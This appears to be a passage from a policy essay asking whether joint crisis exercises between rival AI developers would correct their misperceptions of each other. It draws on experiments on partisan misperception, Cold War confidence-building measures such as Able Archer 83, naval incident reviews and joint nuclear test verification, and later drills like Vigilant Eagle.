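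The second row shows that A learns more from a game when B's team does something unflattering. B's people have little reason to look careless on purpose, so A's belief drops from 0.3 to 0.10 after a release. An exercise might therefore be better at correcting A's belief when A has overrated B than when A has underrated B.

Repeating the game corrects A's belief only slowly. Two delays in a row would bring A's estimate to 0.49, and a third would bring it to 0.59. This holds only if each game is independent evidence, which is not the case when the same five people from B play to the same audience each time.

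A costly signal is an act that would leave someone who did not mean it worse off. Fearon's five common examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making a public statement that would lose a leader support at home if it proved false. The last is the easiest for a company to copy, since B can publicly promise its customers that it will delay, and would lose some of them if it didn't. Opening its records may leave B hardly any worse off, but it is persuasive because a careless B can't easily show a delay that never happened. Fearon noted that talk can also become believable when the two sides deal with each other often enough in similar situations to build a reputation. On that argument, a yearly exercise would be more useful than a single one, if A checks afterwards whether B did what its team said it would.

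### Wrong beliefs that an exercise can create

The 0.6 in the calculation reflects the assumption that players behave better in a game than their companies would in reality, but they can also behave worse. In almost every session of the race game Intelligence Rising, the facilitators asked the team about to deploy a radically powerful AI whether it wanted to delay because of imminent safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever did, although many of the players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. But the game has formal victory conditions, and the players had no customers to protect and no law to obey. Players who represent their own employer in front of a rival would probably lean towards caution. In both cases the setting partly shapes how players behave, so a rival who takes the result at face value will misjudge them.

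If B declines to come, the organisers might have some of A's staff play B, which would make A's guesses about B more vivid but not more accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players, who were mostly American and European, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, but saw no clear sign that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

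When B does take part, its choice of delegates can mislead A, even if B doesn't intend it to. If B sends its safety team, A will watch B's most cautious people make a decision that someone absent from the exercise would make in reality. In the table, a delay by such a team should raise A's estimate only from 0.3 to 0.32. If A doesn't realise how B picked the team, its estimate will rise to 0.39 instead. If A treats the game as a real past decision, its estimate will rise to 0.66 and it will delay its own release.

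The scenario can also mislead participants. Suppose the writers make B's fictional model easy to jailbreak because the story needs a way in for the criminals. Three months later, someone at A may remember that B's model is easy to jailbreak and forget where the idea came from. In Intelligence Rising, the designers changed beliefs on purpose. They made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that players would come away thinking that progress might be quicker than they had assumed. To the designers' chagrin, the real pace turned out closer to the game's than to their own forecasts. Players happened to learn a good lesson, but they would have learned a false one just as well through the same technique.

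The people who run a game can also be misled by it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that facilitating their game had made them much more worried about a race between states leading to war. But they had written the rules and judged which actions succeeded, so some of what they learned must have come from their own assumptions. They acknowledge that designing and running the game let them steer its stories. This is a reason for A and B to have someone from neither company decide what happens when the players try something unexpected.

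A game can still correct a belief by showing A a possibility it hadn't considered, such as that a rival might need approval from a vice-president who is asleep. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players generally arrived fairly sure how AI would develop and left with more respect for the uncertainty. This is the facilitators' impression, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

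### Experiments on beliefs about opponents

The best controlled evidence on correcting people's beliefs about their opponents' views comes from party politics, and it doesn't involve exercises. Researchers asked people to guess the other side's views, told some of them the actual views, and tested whether participants' attitudes changed.

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in all. In the first experiment, 408 Americans read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for example by making a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some read that their own party was doing this and guessed how much members of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and reported how much they disliked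 it themselves. The guesses were much too high. In the researchers' statistical model, a true average of 50 on the 100-point scale corresponded to a guess of about 82. In a later experiment with a nationally representative sample of 536, it corresponded to a guess of about 68.

Two of their other results are relevant to rival companies. People who read only about a "Party A" and a "Party B" overestimated the hostility about as much as people who knew the parties' names, so a competitive setting alone seems to be enough to cause the error. When 499 people instead read about one party giving something up for the other's benefit, their guesses were about right. Companies A and B are in both situations, since they compete for customers and both want to stop the criminals. An exercise built around a shared enemy may therefore help people judge each other accurately, but the effect may not last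 once they return to work.

Lees and Cikara then told people how inaccurate their guesses had been. This made them less inclined to attribute bad motives to the other party, especially if their guesses had been further off. Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues, including Lees and Cikara, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries in *The general fault in our fault lines*. Both the exaggerated guesses and the benefit of correcting them broadly held up. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) reported from four studies that Americans greatly overestimate their opponents' support for political violence, and that learning the truth makes them less supportive of violence themselves. The studies had 4,741 participants in total, according to the preprint.

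*Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes similar results among Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Large majorities of both groups opposed violence but thought the other group was much less opposed. Showing them the real figures strengthened their own opposition.

Other researchers have had much less success. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In new experiments with 2,846 Americans, corrections changed what participants believed about the other party's members, policies and support for undemocratic practices, but had no consistent effect on participants' hostility or their own support for violence and undemocratic practices. The same researchers surveyed 9,810 partisans over a year and found that a person's estimate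 of the other side often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next, while hostility stayed fairly stable. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information.

These studies mostly agree that correcting a belief about an opponent is fairly easy, at least for a while, and differ over whether anything else changes as a result. For A and B, correcting the belief is useful in itself, because A might call B sooner if it knew B would welcome the call, even if A's staff liked B no better. But Druckman's finding is a bad sign for a one-day exercise, since A's staff go straight back to rumours, hostile press coverage and sales meetings about beating B.

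The analogy is also weak in places. In these experiments the researchers knew the truth from surveys and told people, whereas in an exercise A can judge only by what B says and does. The researchers also nearly always told people that the other side was less hostile than they had feared. A may need to hear that B is worse than it thought, and these experiments don't show how well people accept such news.

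However, an exercise could borrow the method directly. Before the two teams meet, a neutral organiser could privately ask each team what it thinks of the other and how it thinks the other sees it, then show everyone the answers side by side. This would cost little, and it has more experimental support than any other part of an exercise.

Meeting the other side in person has been tested less rigorously. In a doctoral dissertation, Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and White people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. People who had more positive contact with the other group had more accurate ideas of how it saw them. Contact might have made their ideas more accurate, but people who already knew that the other group didn't dislike them might also have been more willing to make friends with its members.

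### A fair test

An organiser could test with modest effort whether a joint exercise makes developers' beliefs more accurate. The essential step is to record the beliefs beforehand. A few days before the exercise, each player from A would privately answer perhaps twenty questions about B, giving a probability for each, and B's players would do the same for A. Neither company would see the other's individual answers.

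Most questions need answers that somebody can check now, such as whether B had a person on duty last weekend with the power to close accounts, or whether B held back any release in the past year to finish a safeguard. A neutral party would get the true answers from each company and keep them confidential. Some questions should cover what B's players believe, such as how many of them expect A to report a serious incident to the police, because B's own questionnaires supply the answer. Nobody can check what B would do in a crisis that hasn't happened, but the organiser can ask for forecasts of real decisions due in the next few months and check them later.

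Each forecast's score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If B did hold back a release and A's player had said 0.3, the score is 0.49. A revised forecast of 0.39 scores 0.37, and 0.66 scores 0.12. The organiser should choose questions so that roughly half the true answers reflect badly on the company concerned. Otherwise an exercise that only made everybody friendlier would seem to have made them more accurate.

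The exercise also needs a comparison group, because people's answers change between surveys even without an exercise. Suppose each person's estimate moves by about 20 points between surveys for no particular reason, roughly as the American partisans' did. With ten players and ten people in the comparison group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 points between the groups' average changes. B's team delaying in the game has an effect of about the same size, from 0.3 to 0.39, so a single small exercise could not detect it, though it could detect a jump from 0.3 to 0.66. Detecting the smaller effect would require pooling results from several exercises or several pairs of companies.

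The players should be compared with colleagues who spend the same day reading a briefing with everything B was willing to put in writing. If the comparison group carried on with its normal work instead, and the players improved more, the reason might be that they had heard some facts about B, which a memo could have supplied. Comparing them with the briefing group would show what the rehearsal itself adds. Companies could assign people to the two groups at random and let the briefing group take part in the next exercise. The two groups would have to avoid discussing B until the last questionnaire, which would be hard for colleagues who have lunch together.

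The organiser should repeat the questions some months later. By then the players will have forgotten some of what they learned and picked up new rumours. B may also have changed its procedures, so the neutral party has to collect the true answers again. For example, if a player learned B's duty rota in May and B abolished it in July, the player now has a wrong belief that came from the exercise. The follow-up could also record whether anybody at A has called anybody at B since the exercise, and about what.

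## Did Cold War exercises reduce misperception?

Between 1972 and 1992, American and Soviet officials tried many of the things an AI developer might try with a rival. They announced their exercises in advance, let the other side's officers watch, reviewed each other's complaints once a year, and measured each other's nuclear tests. Some eventually met to ask what the other side had been thinking during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The two sides never rehearsed the same invented crisis together, so none of this was a joint scenario exercise, but it is evidence about the parts that such an exercise would combine. The best-known exercise of the period, which NATO ran alone, may have made misperception worse.

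### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an exercise held every autumn in which NATO's headquarters staff practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and passing the order down. *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, by historian Simon Miles (2020), describes the 1983 script, in which the Soviet Union invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crosses into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, though some accounts give 2 November as the start date.

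The exercise came at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Soviet officers also had reason to distrust exercises, because their own war plans often used exercises as cover for an attack. In 1968 the Soviet Union had used them to get troops into Czechoslovakia.

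The 1983 exercise also differed from earlier ones. According to a British intelligence summary republished by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving to nuclear use. For the first time, messages before the exercise moved forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises a 1990 review by a panel that advised the US president on intelligence. The review stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive, a private group, published it. The panel found that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, significantly more than in earlier years. From 4 to 10 November the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, suspended all other military flights, probably to keep as many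 aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise American readiness. The panel thought he had acted correctly, but on instinct.

The panel drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a real NATO strike. These findings contradicted a 1984 American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

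Miles thinks the 1984 estimate was right. In the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, he found that East German officers had known the script in advance and had written that its nuclear stage reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's actual view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of war preparations. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to fire. The alert was limited, and it ended on 9 November, the day the script turned nuclear and a disguised attack would have been easiest. The Soviet leadership discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November.

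Miles also traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky said that RYaN, a KGB project that looked for signs of a surprise attack, had raised the alarm. According to Miles, RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its staff didn't settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

The panel has better evidence about what some air units did, and Miles has better evidence about what the leaders discussed. Both could be right if local commanders prepared in earnest while Moscow hardly noticed. The panel interviewed no Soviet officials, and Miles couldn't use the KGB's archives, which remain largely closed. Many of the Soviet officers he quotes were speaking years later, when they may not have wanted to admit to a panic. In February 1984 the Soviet General Staff complained, in a confidential analysis in a military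 journal, that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression". The analysis wasn't written as propaganda for foreigners, but a military journal might also have reasons to exaggerate a threat.

On either reading, one side misjudged the other. If the panel is right, some Soviet commanders mistook a rehearsal for a possible attack, and if Miles is right, experienced Americans spent years believing in a Soviet panic that never happened. The panel faulted the American agencies for assuming that the Kremlin knew, as they did, that the United States wasn't going to start a war. A could easily make the same error about B.

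The US government had tried to look harmless by keeping President Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise. A week after it ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended to attack. That assurance would have been weak evidence, since a government planning an attack would have said the same.

### Notice and observers

Rules on giving notice already existed in 1983, but they applied to troop manoeuvres. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the two blocs and Europe's neutral states had agreed to announce large manoeuvres, partly to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities" (quoted in *CSCE Confidence-Building Measures (CBMs)*). Two months after Able Archer, 35 states began negotiating stricter rules in Stockholm. They finished in September 1986, and the rules took effect at the start of 1987.

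| | Notice | Exercises that states must announce | Exercises that observers may attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | more than 25,000 troops | at the host's discretion |
| Stockholm, 1986: ground exercises | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops |
| Stockholm, 1986: amphibious landings and parachute drops | 42 days | 3,000 troops | 5,000 troops |

One online copy of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) gives 7,000 troops instead of 17,000 as the threshold for observers at ground exercises. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a threshold of 7,000 would have made states invite observers to exercises too small to require announcement.

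Each state could send two observers. The host had to give them a map and brief them on the exercise's purpose and phases, so that they could confirm the exercise was "non-threatening in character". It didn't have to show them restricted sites. If a commander called an alert without warning the troops, the state had to announce it when the troops started moving. A state that still had doubts could demand an inspection.

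Before the rules, a large unannounced troop movement might have meant an attack or an ordinary exercise. Once every state had promised 42 days' notice, an unannounced movement on that scale was a clear warning sign. An announced one was less frightening because other states had known about it for weeks and observers could check it. A and B could use a similar rule. In the crisis they rehearse, B takes A's silence for a cover-up. If both had promised to report any confirmed finding within a day, B could reasonably take A's silence to mean that A had confirmed nothing, provided that B trusted A to keep the promise.

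States seem to have followed the rules on military exercises. A British defence minister told Parliament that there were eight observable Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO ones in 1987, and that Britain had sent observers to all the relevant ones (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1988). Another defence minister said the next year that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the rules (Hansard, 1989), and a Foreign Office minister later said that inspections on demand had become "routine and regular" (Hansard, 1990). These statements show compliance, but nobody seems to have asked the observers what they had expected to see and whether the visit changed their minds.

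The Stockholm rules would have covered only part of what happened in 1983. Before Able Archer, NATO flew 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence, a movement so large that the rules would probably have required NATO to announce it. Able Archer itself was an exercise for headquarters staff, with no large formations in the field, so NATO could have run it again without telling anybody. The states had agreed to announce what they could count, but most of the later argument about the 1983 exercises was over messages, which the rules did not cover.

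### Yearly reviews at sea

The agreement on incidents at sea, which the US and Soviet navies signed in May 1972, has the longest record of regular meetings. Their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, risking collisions or worse. The agreement set procedures for operating at close quarters and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, it left out submarine encounters because the Americans insisted.

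The two navies also agreed to meet every year. According to the U.S. Navy's account of the 2021 meeting, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, they discuss the past year's encounters between ships and interceptions of aircraft. These meetings are closer to what A and B need than a troop count is, because each navy knows what its own captain meant but saw only what the other captain did. Meeting every year lets them compare accounts while people still remember the events.

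The 1980 meeting was the hardest test for the agreement, because relations had worsened sharply and the Americans had complaints about incidents involving the landing ship Harlan County and others. A legal adviser in Washington warned against a step that might let Moscow say the Americans had broken the agreement, and argued that they should seek redress at the review. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), the American delegation was in Moscow two weeks later discussing the incidents, though it declined the extravagant parties.

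It is harder to tell whether the agreement reduced the number of incidents. Reliable yearly counts from before and after 1972 are hard to find, so the case rests mainly on the judgement of naval writers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* credits the agreement with improving how the two navies behaved, but notes that the meetings had sometimes stopped for several years. In 2016 Russian aircraft flew very close to American ships and planes. The naval historian David Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called these encounters "rare hiccups" in a 44-year agreement. That summer, however, Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported several aggressive encounters over the previous year, two of them within a month.

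Even reliable incident counts would need careful interpretation. Incidents would fall if the navies sailed near each other less often, even if neither understood the other better. A yearly meeting might also increase the count, because captains have more reason to file complaints when they know someone will raise them.

The 2016 flights probably weren't misunderstandings, since Russian pilots know that passing close to a destroyer looks threatening. The American navy's chief said his side told the Russians at that year's meeting that such behaviour wasn't helpful and that a slight miscalculation could cause a collision. A yearly review can help captains who misread each other's manoeuvres, but it does much less to stop deliberate intimidation.

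### Measuring each other's bombs

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the clearest Cold War case in which two rivals settled a factual dispute by taking measurements together. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 neither had ratified the treaty, because they couldn't agree on how to check the size of an explosion.

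Washington wanted to measure nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens as the shock wave crushes it. A stronger explosion crushes it faster. This method is direct but requires foreigners to work beside the bomb. Moscow preferred seismic measurement, which picks up the shaking from far away. That is less intrusive, but the same explosion shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others. An observer who misjudges the rock under the other side's test site will get the size of the explosion wrong and may wrongly accuse the other side of cheating.

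In September 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed in principle to hold an experiment but did not agree on the method. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories then joined the diplomats in Geneva. In December the governments agreed that each would measure at least one explosion at the other's test site, using either method. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* gave the planned size as 100 to 150 kilotons and reported that any method that proved accurate would be written into the treaty. Preparatory site visits were due to start in January. Scientists from both countries measured the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

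On the day of the second test, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX, our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). It announced this as a party to the dispute, within hours of the explosion, so the statement isn't an independent finding about accuracy. The tests did show that each side would let the other bring instruments into one of its most secret places, and that the visitors could do their work there. They also helped the Soviet method, because once scientists have measured an explosion from close by, they know how much shaking a bomb of that size causes at that site and can read later seismic records more accurately.

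The US Senate consented to the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) says the success of the experiments led to ratification. The experiments probably helped, since they removed an objection that had stood for over a decade. But more than two years passed between the second test and ratification, and the Cold War largely ended in that time. Verification may also have been only part of the original obstacle, since several US administrations had been reluctant to accept limits on testing new weapons.

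The nuclear experiment was closer to A choosing which of B's past records to inspect than to A watching B's team in a game. Neither government had to believe the other's account of an explosion, because each had its own instruments in the ground. The experiment was also narrow in purpose, since each side learned how well it could measure the other's tests but nothing about when the other would use a weapon. Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent is a joint evaluation like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

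### What former enemies had believed

The conferences on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were the only Cold War project in which former opponents met to compare what each had believed about the other. The researchers James Blight and Janet Lang organised the series with colleagues and called their method critical oral history. They brought the crisis's decision-makers together with scholars and declassified documents. Nobody read prepared papers. UNH Magazine's *Peace Not War* reports that participants shouted at each other and sometimes walked out.

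The first conference, in Florida in 1987, brought together President Kennedy's surviving advisers and American scholars. They learned how frightened some of Kennedy's team had been and how calm others were. David Welch, one of the scholars, recalls in UNH Magazine that they also realised they "needed to know what the other side was feeling". Three Soviets came to the next meeting, in Massachusetts that October. The Los Angeles Times' *Participants Meet in Moscow* reports that they had been close to the Soviet leadership but not intimately involved in the crisis. Cuban officials joined in Moscow in January 1989. Fidel Castro attended the fifth conference, in Havana in January 1992, along with Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary.

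The conferences changed some beliefs a good deal. The familiar American account had centred on the White House and largely ignored Cuba. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War documents, credits newly released records and the Havana conferences with showing that Castro had acted independently, including in the decisions to fire on American aircraft on the most dangerous day. At Havana, a Soviet general revealed that warheads for short-range nuclear weapons had already been on the island when American planners, unaware of them, prepared to invade. McNamara and others concluded that war had been much closer than they had thought. Blight and Lang write for the History News Network that what Castro and McNamara learned from each other haunted both for the rest of their lives.

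The conferences therefore made people's beliefs both more accurate and more alarming. A useful exercise between A and B might do the same. The conferences also support including both companies, since the Americans in Florida could establish only what Americans had felt.

This evidence is limited because much of the praise comes from the organisers and thirty-year-old memories are unreliable, although scholars could check those memories against the documents. The lesson also came too late to help anyone in 1962. By 1992 McNamara had been out of the Pentagon for more than two decades, and the Soviet Union had just dissolved. Retired people can be frank partly because the facts no longer give an opponent any advantage. A's and B's staff might be less frank because they would be discussing models still on sale.

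### Would relations have improved anyway?

Scholars of European security generally regard the measures on notice and observation as a success. Lachowski and Rotfeld, in *Success or Failure?*, point out that they took hold while talks on cutting the two alliances' forces, which ran from 1973 to 1987, failed. But most of the measures date from years when relations were improving for other reasons. The Stockholm agreement, the nuclear experiment and the conferences with Soviet participants all came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, so states may have let inspectors in because they were already less afraid.

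An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that relations improve in ten of twenty years and worsen in the other ten, and that states misread each other's manoeuvres once in every improving year and three times in every worsening one. Suppose also that inspections have no effect, but states allow them in eight improving years and only two worsening ones. There would be 14 misreadings in the ten years with inspections (8 × 1 + 2 × 3) and 26 in the ten without (2 × 1 + 8 × 3), so inspections would seem to have cut misreadings nearly in half.

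Cases from years of high tension are therefore better evidence. In 1980 the yearly naval review went ahead despite a crisis, and the Americans used it to raise their complaints. The Helsinki rules were less successful, since they were in force throughout 1983 but didn't help during Able Archer. Two cases can't settle much, and a meeting can continue through a tense year without correcting anyone's beliefs.

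Other evidence is informative even though relations were improving. A thaw might explain why the Soviet Union let American scientists into Semipalatinsk, but not what their instruments measured there. Similarly, better relations made it possible for Castro and McNamara to meet, but they were surprised by facts about 1962. The strongest evidence that particular beliefs were corrected comes from measurement and the comparison of past records. For observers and yearly meetings, there is evidence that states kept their promises and, less firmly, that they behaved better, which may have made each side's beliefs about the other more accurate.

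### How AI developers differ from states

According to Miles, one reason the Warsaw Pact stayed fairly calm in 1983 was that it had a spy at NATO headquarters and could intercept NATO's communications. A has no lawful equivalent at B, so it depends more on what B chooses to show. A does have one advantage over a Cold War government, which is that it can buy access to B's product and try it out. People also move between AI companies far more easily than officers changed sides, and they bring some understanding of their old employer, though contracts may forbid them to share the details.

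Developers also need information about each other that is harder to measure. An observer can estimate the number of tanks in a field, and a cable can measure the yield of a nuclear explosion, but there is no agreed unit for how well a company guards its model. B can also change its model or its filters overnight, so what a visitor learns in March may be mostly out of date by June. Yearly meetings suited navies whose ships stayed in service for decades, but AI developers would probably need to meet more often.

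An exercise by one developer is unlikely to look like preparation for an attack on another, but it could cause a similar misunderstanding on a smaller scale. If A's staff quietly test B's model by opening accounts and asking how to make a pathogen, B's monitors will see what looks like criminal activity, and may close the accounts or report them to the police. If B then learns that A opened them, it may suspect A of looking for an embarrassing story. A could prevent this by giving one named person at B a few days' notice. B would have to agree not to treat the test accounts differently, because otherwise A would learn only how B behaves when it knows that A is watching.

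AI developers have a common opponent in criminals who misuse AI, whereas NATO and the Warsaw Pact were preparing to fight each other. This should make some facts easier for developers to share. But a company can gain customers almost immediately when a rival is embarrassed, and competition law limits what companies can agree to.

The biggest difference between the Cold War rivals and AI developers is that companies are subject to governments. Nobody could order Moscow to admit American scientists to Semipalatinsk, so the two sides had to bargain until both saw an advantage. A government could pass a law requiring developer B to open its logs to an inspector. The inspector would then know how careful B is, but developer A would still be guessing unless the inspector could share some of the findings.

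## What came of joint exercises between rival states after the Cold War?

After the Cold War, some rival governments rehearsed invented crises together. In a few of these exercises, the threat came from a third party, such as a hijacker or an unidentified hacker. Those few are the closest states have come to the scenario that companies A and B want to rehearse, in which criminals are misusing an AI model and neither company knows whose model it is.

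### A hijacked airliner over the Bering Sea

Russia and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace, practised responding to a hijacked airliner in an exercise called Vigilant Eagle. If hijackers flew an airliner from Alaska towards Russia, American fighters could follow it only as far as Russian airspace. Russian fighters would have to be ready to take over, which would mean flying towards American jets at a tense moment. Each side would need to know whom to call, what to say, and that the other's fighters were coming for the airliner.

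The first live version began in Alaska on 8 August 2010 and lasted three days, according to The Moscow Times' *Unique Exercise to Test U.S.-Russian Hijack Response* (2010). A business jet stood in for the airliner. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American F-22s took off to intercept it and handed it over to Russian Su-27s as it neared Russian airspace. In another drill, the Su-27s escorted it back towards Alaska and handed it to the F-22s. Civil air traffic controllers also took part.

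The planners chose a hijacking scenario because both governments were bound to oppose hijacking. Colonel Balfe, a NORAD officer, says in the U.S. Air Force's *Vigilant Eagle tests NORAD, Russian response* that everyone agreed on preventing air terrorism "regardless of other geopolitical events". He hoped that participants would leave with a common understanding of how they would communicate in a real crisis. This aim was modest, and an observer could more or less check whether it was met.

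The exercise became a yearly event. Russia and NORAD flew it again on 5–9 August 2011, as Orland (2011), in *Partnered again*, reports. In 2012 they ran it on computers for three days, with players in Colorado, in Alaska and at two Russian bases, according to DVIDS's *NORAD, Russia Train to Confront Terrorist Hijackings* (2012). In August 2013 they went back to live flying and added something harder. Fighters from both sides flew up to the airliner together and handed it over within sight of each other. (The numbering is confused. Orland calls the 2011 exercise the second, but Donna Miles, in *Vigilant Eagle continues closer U.S.-Russian cooperation*, calls the 2013 one the fifth in a series based on a 2003 agreement. She may be counting earlier preparatory rounds.)

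NORAD's director of operations, the Canadian general André Viens, said that the 2013 exercise had met all its objectives and that the handover had gone off "without a hitch" (NORAD, 2013). He was one of the people responsible for the exercise, and no outsider seems to have published an evaluation. Nor does anyone seem to have asked the Russian and NORAD officers what they had expected of each other beforehand. Better evidence that the exercises went well is that they became more demanding. Rival air forces don't usually let their fighters approach the same aircraft together, and planners who were alarmed by the other side's pilots in 2010 would hardly have proposed it for a later drill.

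The 2013 exercise went ahead despite already strained relations between Washington and Moscow. In The Moscow Times' *Russian and NORAD Forces Unite for Exercise* (2013), Viens says nobody ever discussed cancelling it. Planning for the next one was due to start that November, according to Defense One's *U.S., Russia, Canada partner in Joint Exercise Vigilant Eagle* (2013). In March 2014, days after Russian troops began taking over Crimea, the US Defense Department suspended its military contacts with Russia, including exercises and planning meetings, and Vigilant Eagle stopped.

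The threat of hijacking, which had justified the exercise, was as serious when the exercise ended in April 2014 as it had been in February. The exercise had no bearing on the quarrel that ended it. In August 2013 a controller could learn from it which Russian officer would answer the phone, but not what the Kremlin would do in Ukraine six months later. Donna Miles reports that the organisers saw the exercise as a step towards closer military cooperation in other areas. That part of the plan failed.

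The hijacked plane is a good model of the criminal group. When A closes the four suspicious accounts, the group moves on to B, which may not be ready to track it. In an exercise, A could tell B what it knows, such as the payment card and the pattern of requests, and then the two could run the same drill from B to A. This would test one procedure that both companies want to work, without requiring either to disclose anything about its next release.

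### Cyber games in Beijing and Washington

In 2011 two think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, organised two games about cyberattacks for American and Chinese officials. Almost everything public about the games comes from one Guardian report in April 2012, which the Mail & Guardian and others republished or summarised. The State Department, the Pentagon and their Chinese counterparts sent officials. DefenceTalk's *US, China engaging in cyber war games* adds that the format let people from American intelligence agencies take part. Diplomats call this arrangement Track 1.5, between official talks and Track II, because serving officials attend but private institutions host.

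The first game took place in Beijing in June and the second in Washington in December, according to International Business Times' *U.S. And China Hold Secret Cyber War Games*. In one scenario, both sides described what they would do if they were hit by a sophisticated virus like Stuxnet, which had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. In the other, each described how it would react if the other side had carried out the attack. Army Technology's *US, China hold secret cyber war games* describes both scenarios, and the virus scenario seems to have come first.

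TheBlaze's *Learn About the Hypothetical War Games* (2012) reports that Jim Lewis of CSIS said the first game went well and the second "not so well". If the attacker was unspecified in the first game and was the other team in the second, the players got on until they had to treat each other as the attacker. This roughly fits the experiments on party politics, in which people guessed their opponents' feelings fairly well when the two sides weren't competing. But it is one remark about two games, and the second might have gone badly for other reasons, such as who attended.

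Lewis said the Chinese had concluded that the balance of power had shifted in their favour, felt that the United States treated them unfairly, and distrusted it. In his account, the Americans looked for ways to change China's behaviour, while the Chinese justified it. If he was right, the Americans learned that the Chinese thought the United States was weaker than the Americans themselves did, which was unwelcome but useful. A's staff would want to know the same sort of thing about B.

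It is harder to say what the Americans misread, because no Chinese player seems to have published an account. One guess starts from the Guardian's report that the sessions gave the Americans a chance to vent their frustration about Chinese hacking and theft. Chinese officials who arrived believing that Washington treated them unfairly, and then spent a day listening to complaints, would probably have gone home more convinced of it. Any Americans who expected the complaints to shame the Chinese officials would then have misjudged their effect. A and B could have the same problem if A's people used the exercise to raise an old grievance, such as B poaching a research team. It would be better to deal with grievances at another meeting.

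The Americans and Chinese planned a third game for May 2012. The two governments opened an official working group on cyber issues in 2013, but China suspended it in May 2014, on the day the United States announced hacking charges against five Chinese military officers.

### Retired officers from India and Pakistan

The US Naval Postgraduate School has run crisis simulations with retired officers from India and Pakistan. The two sides were enemies in these simulations, which makes them more like the Chinese and American teams' second scenario than a hijacking exercise. After a simulation in 2013, the organisers concluded that a limited war between the two countries would be likely to escalate quickly into a full-scale war, with a serious risk of nuclear use. When India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025, they stopped well short of full-scale war. One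 conflict can't refute a claim about likelihood, but it is a reminder that simulations don't predict events.

The more useful lessons from such a game are about how signals are misread. For example, the Pakistani players might move short-range missiles forward to warn India off, and the Indian players might think they are preparing to fire. In a real crisis, nobody would discover the mistake until later, if ever, but in a simulation the Indian team can explain that evening why it panicked, and the Pakistani team can learn that its warning was unclear.

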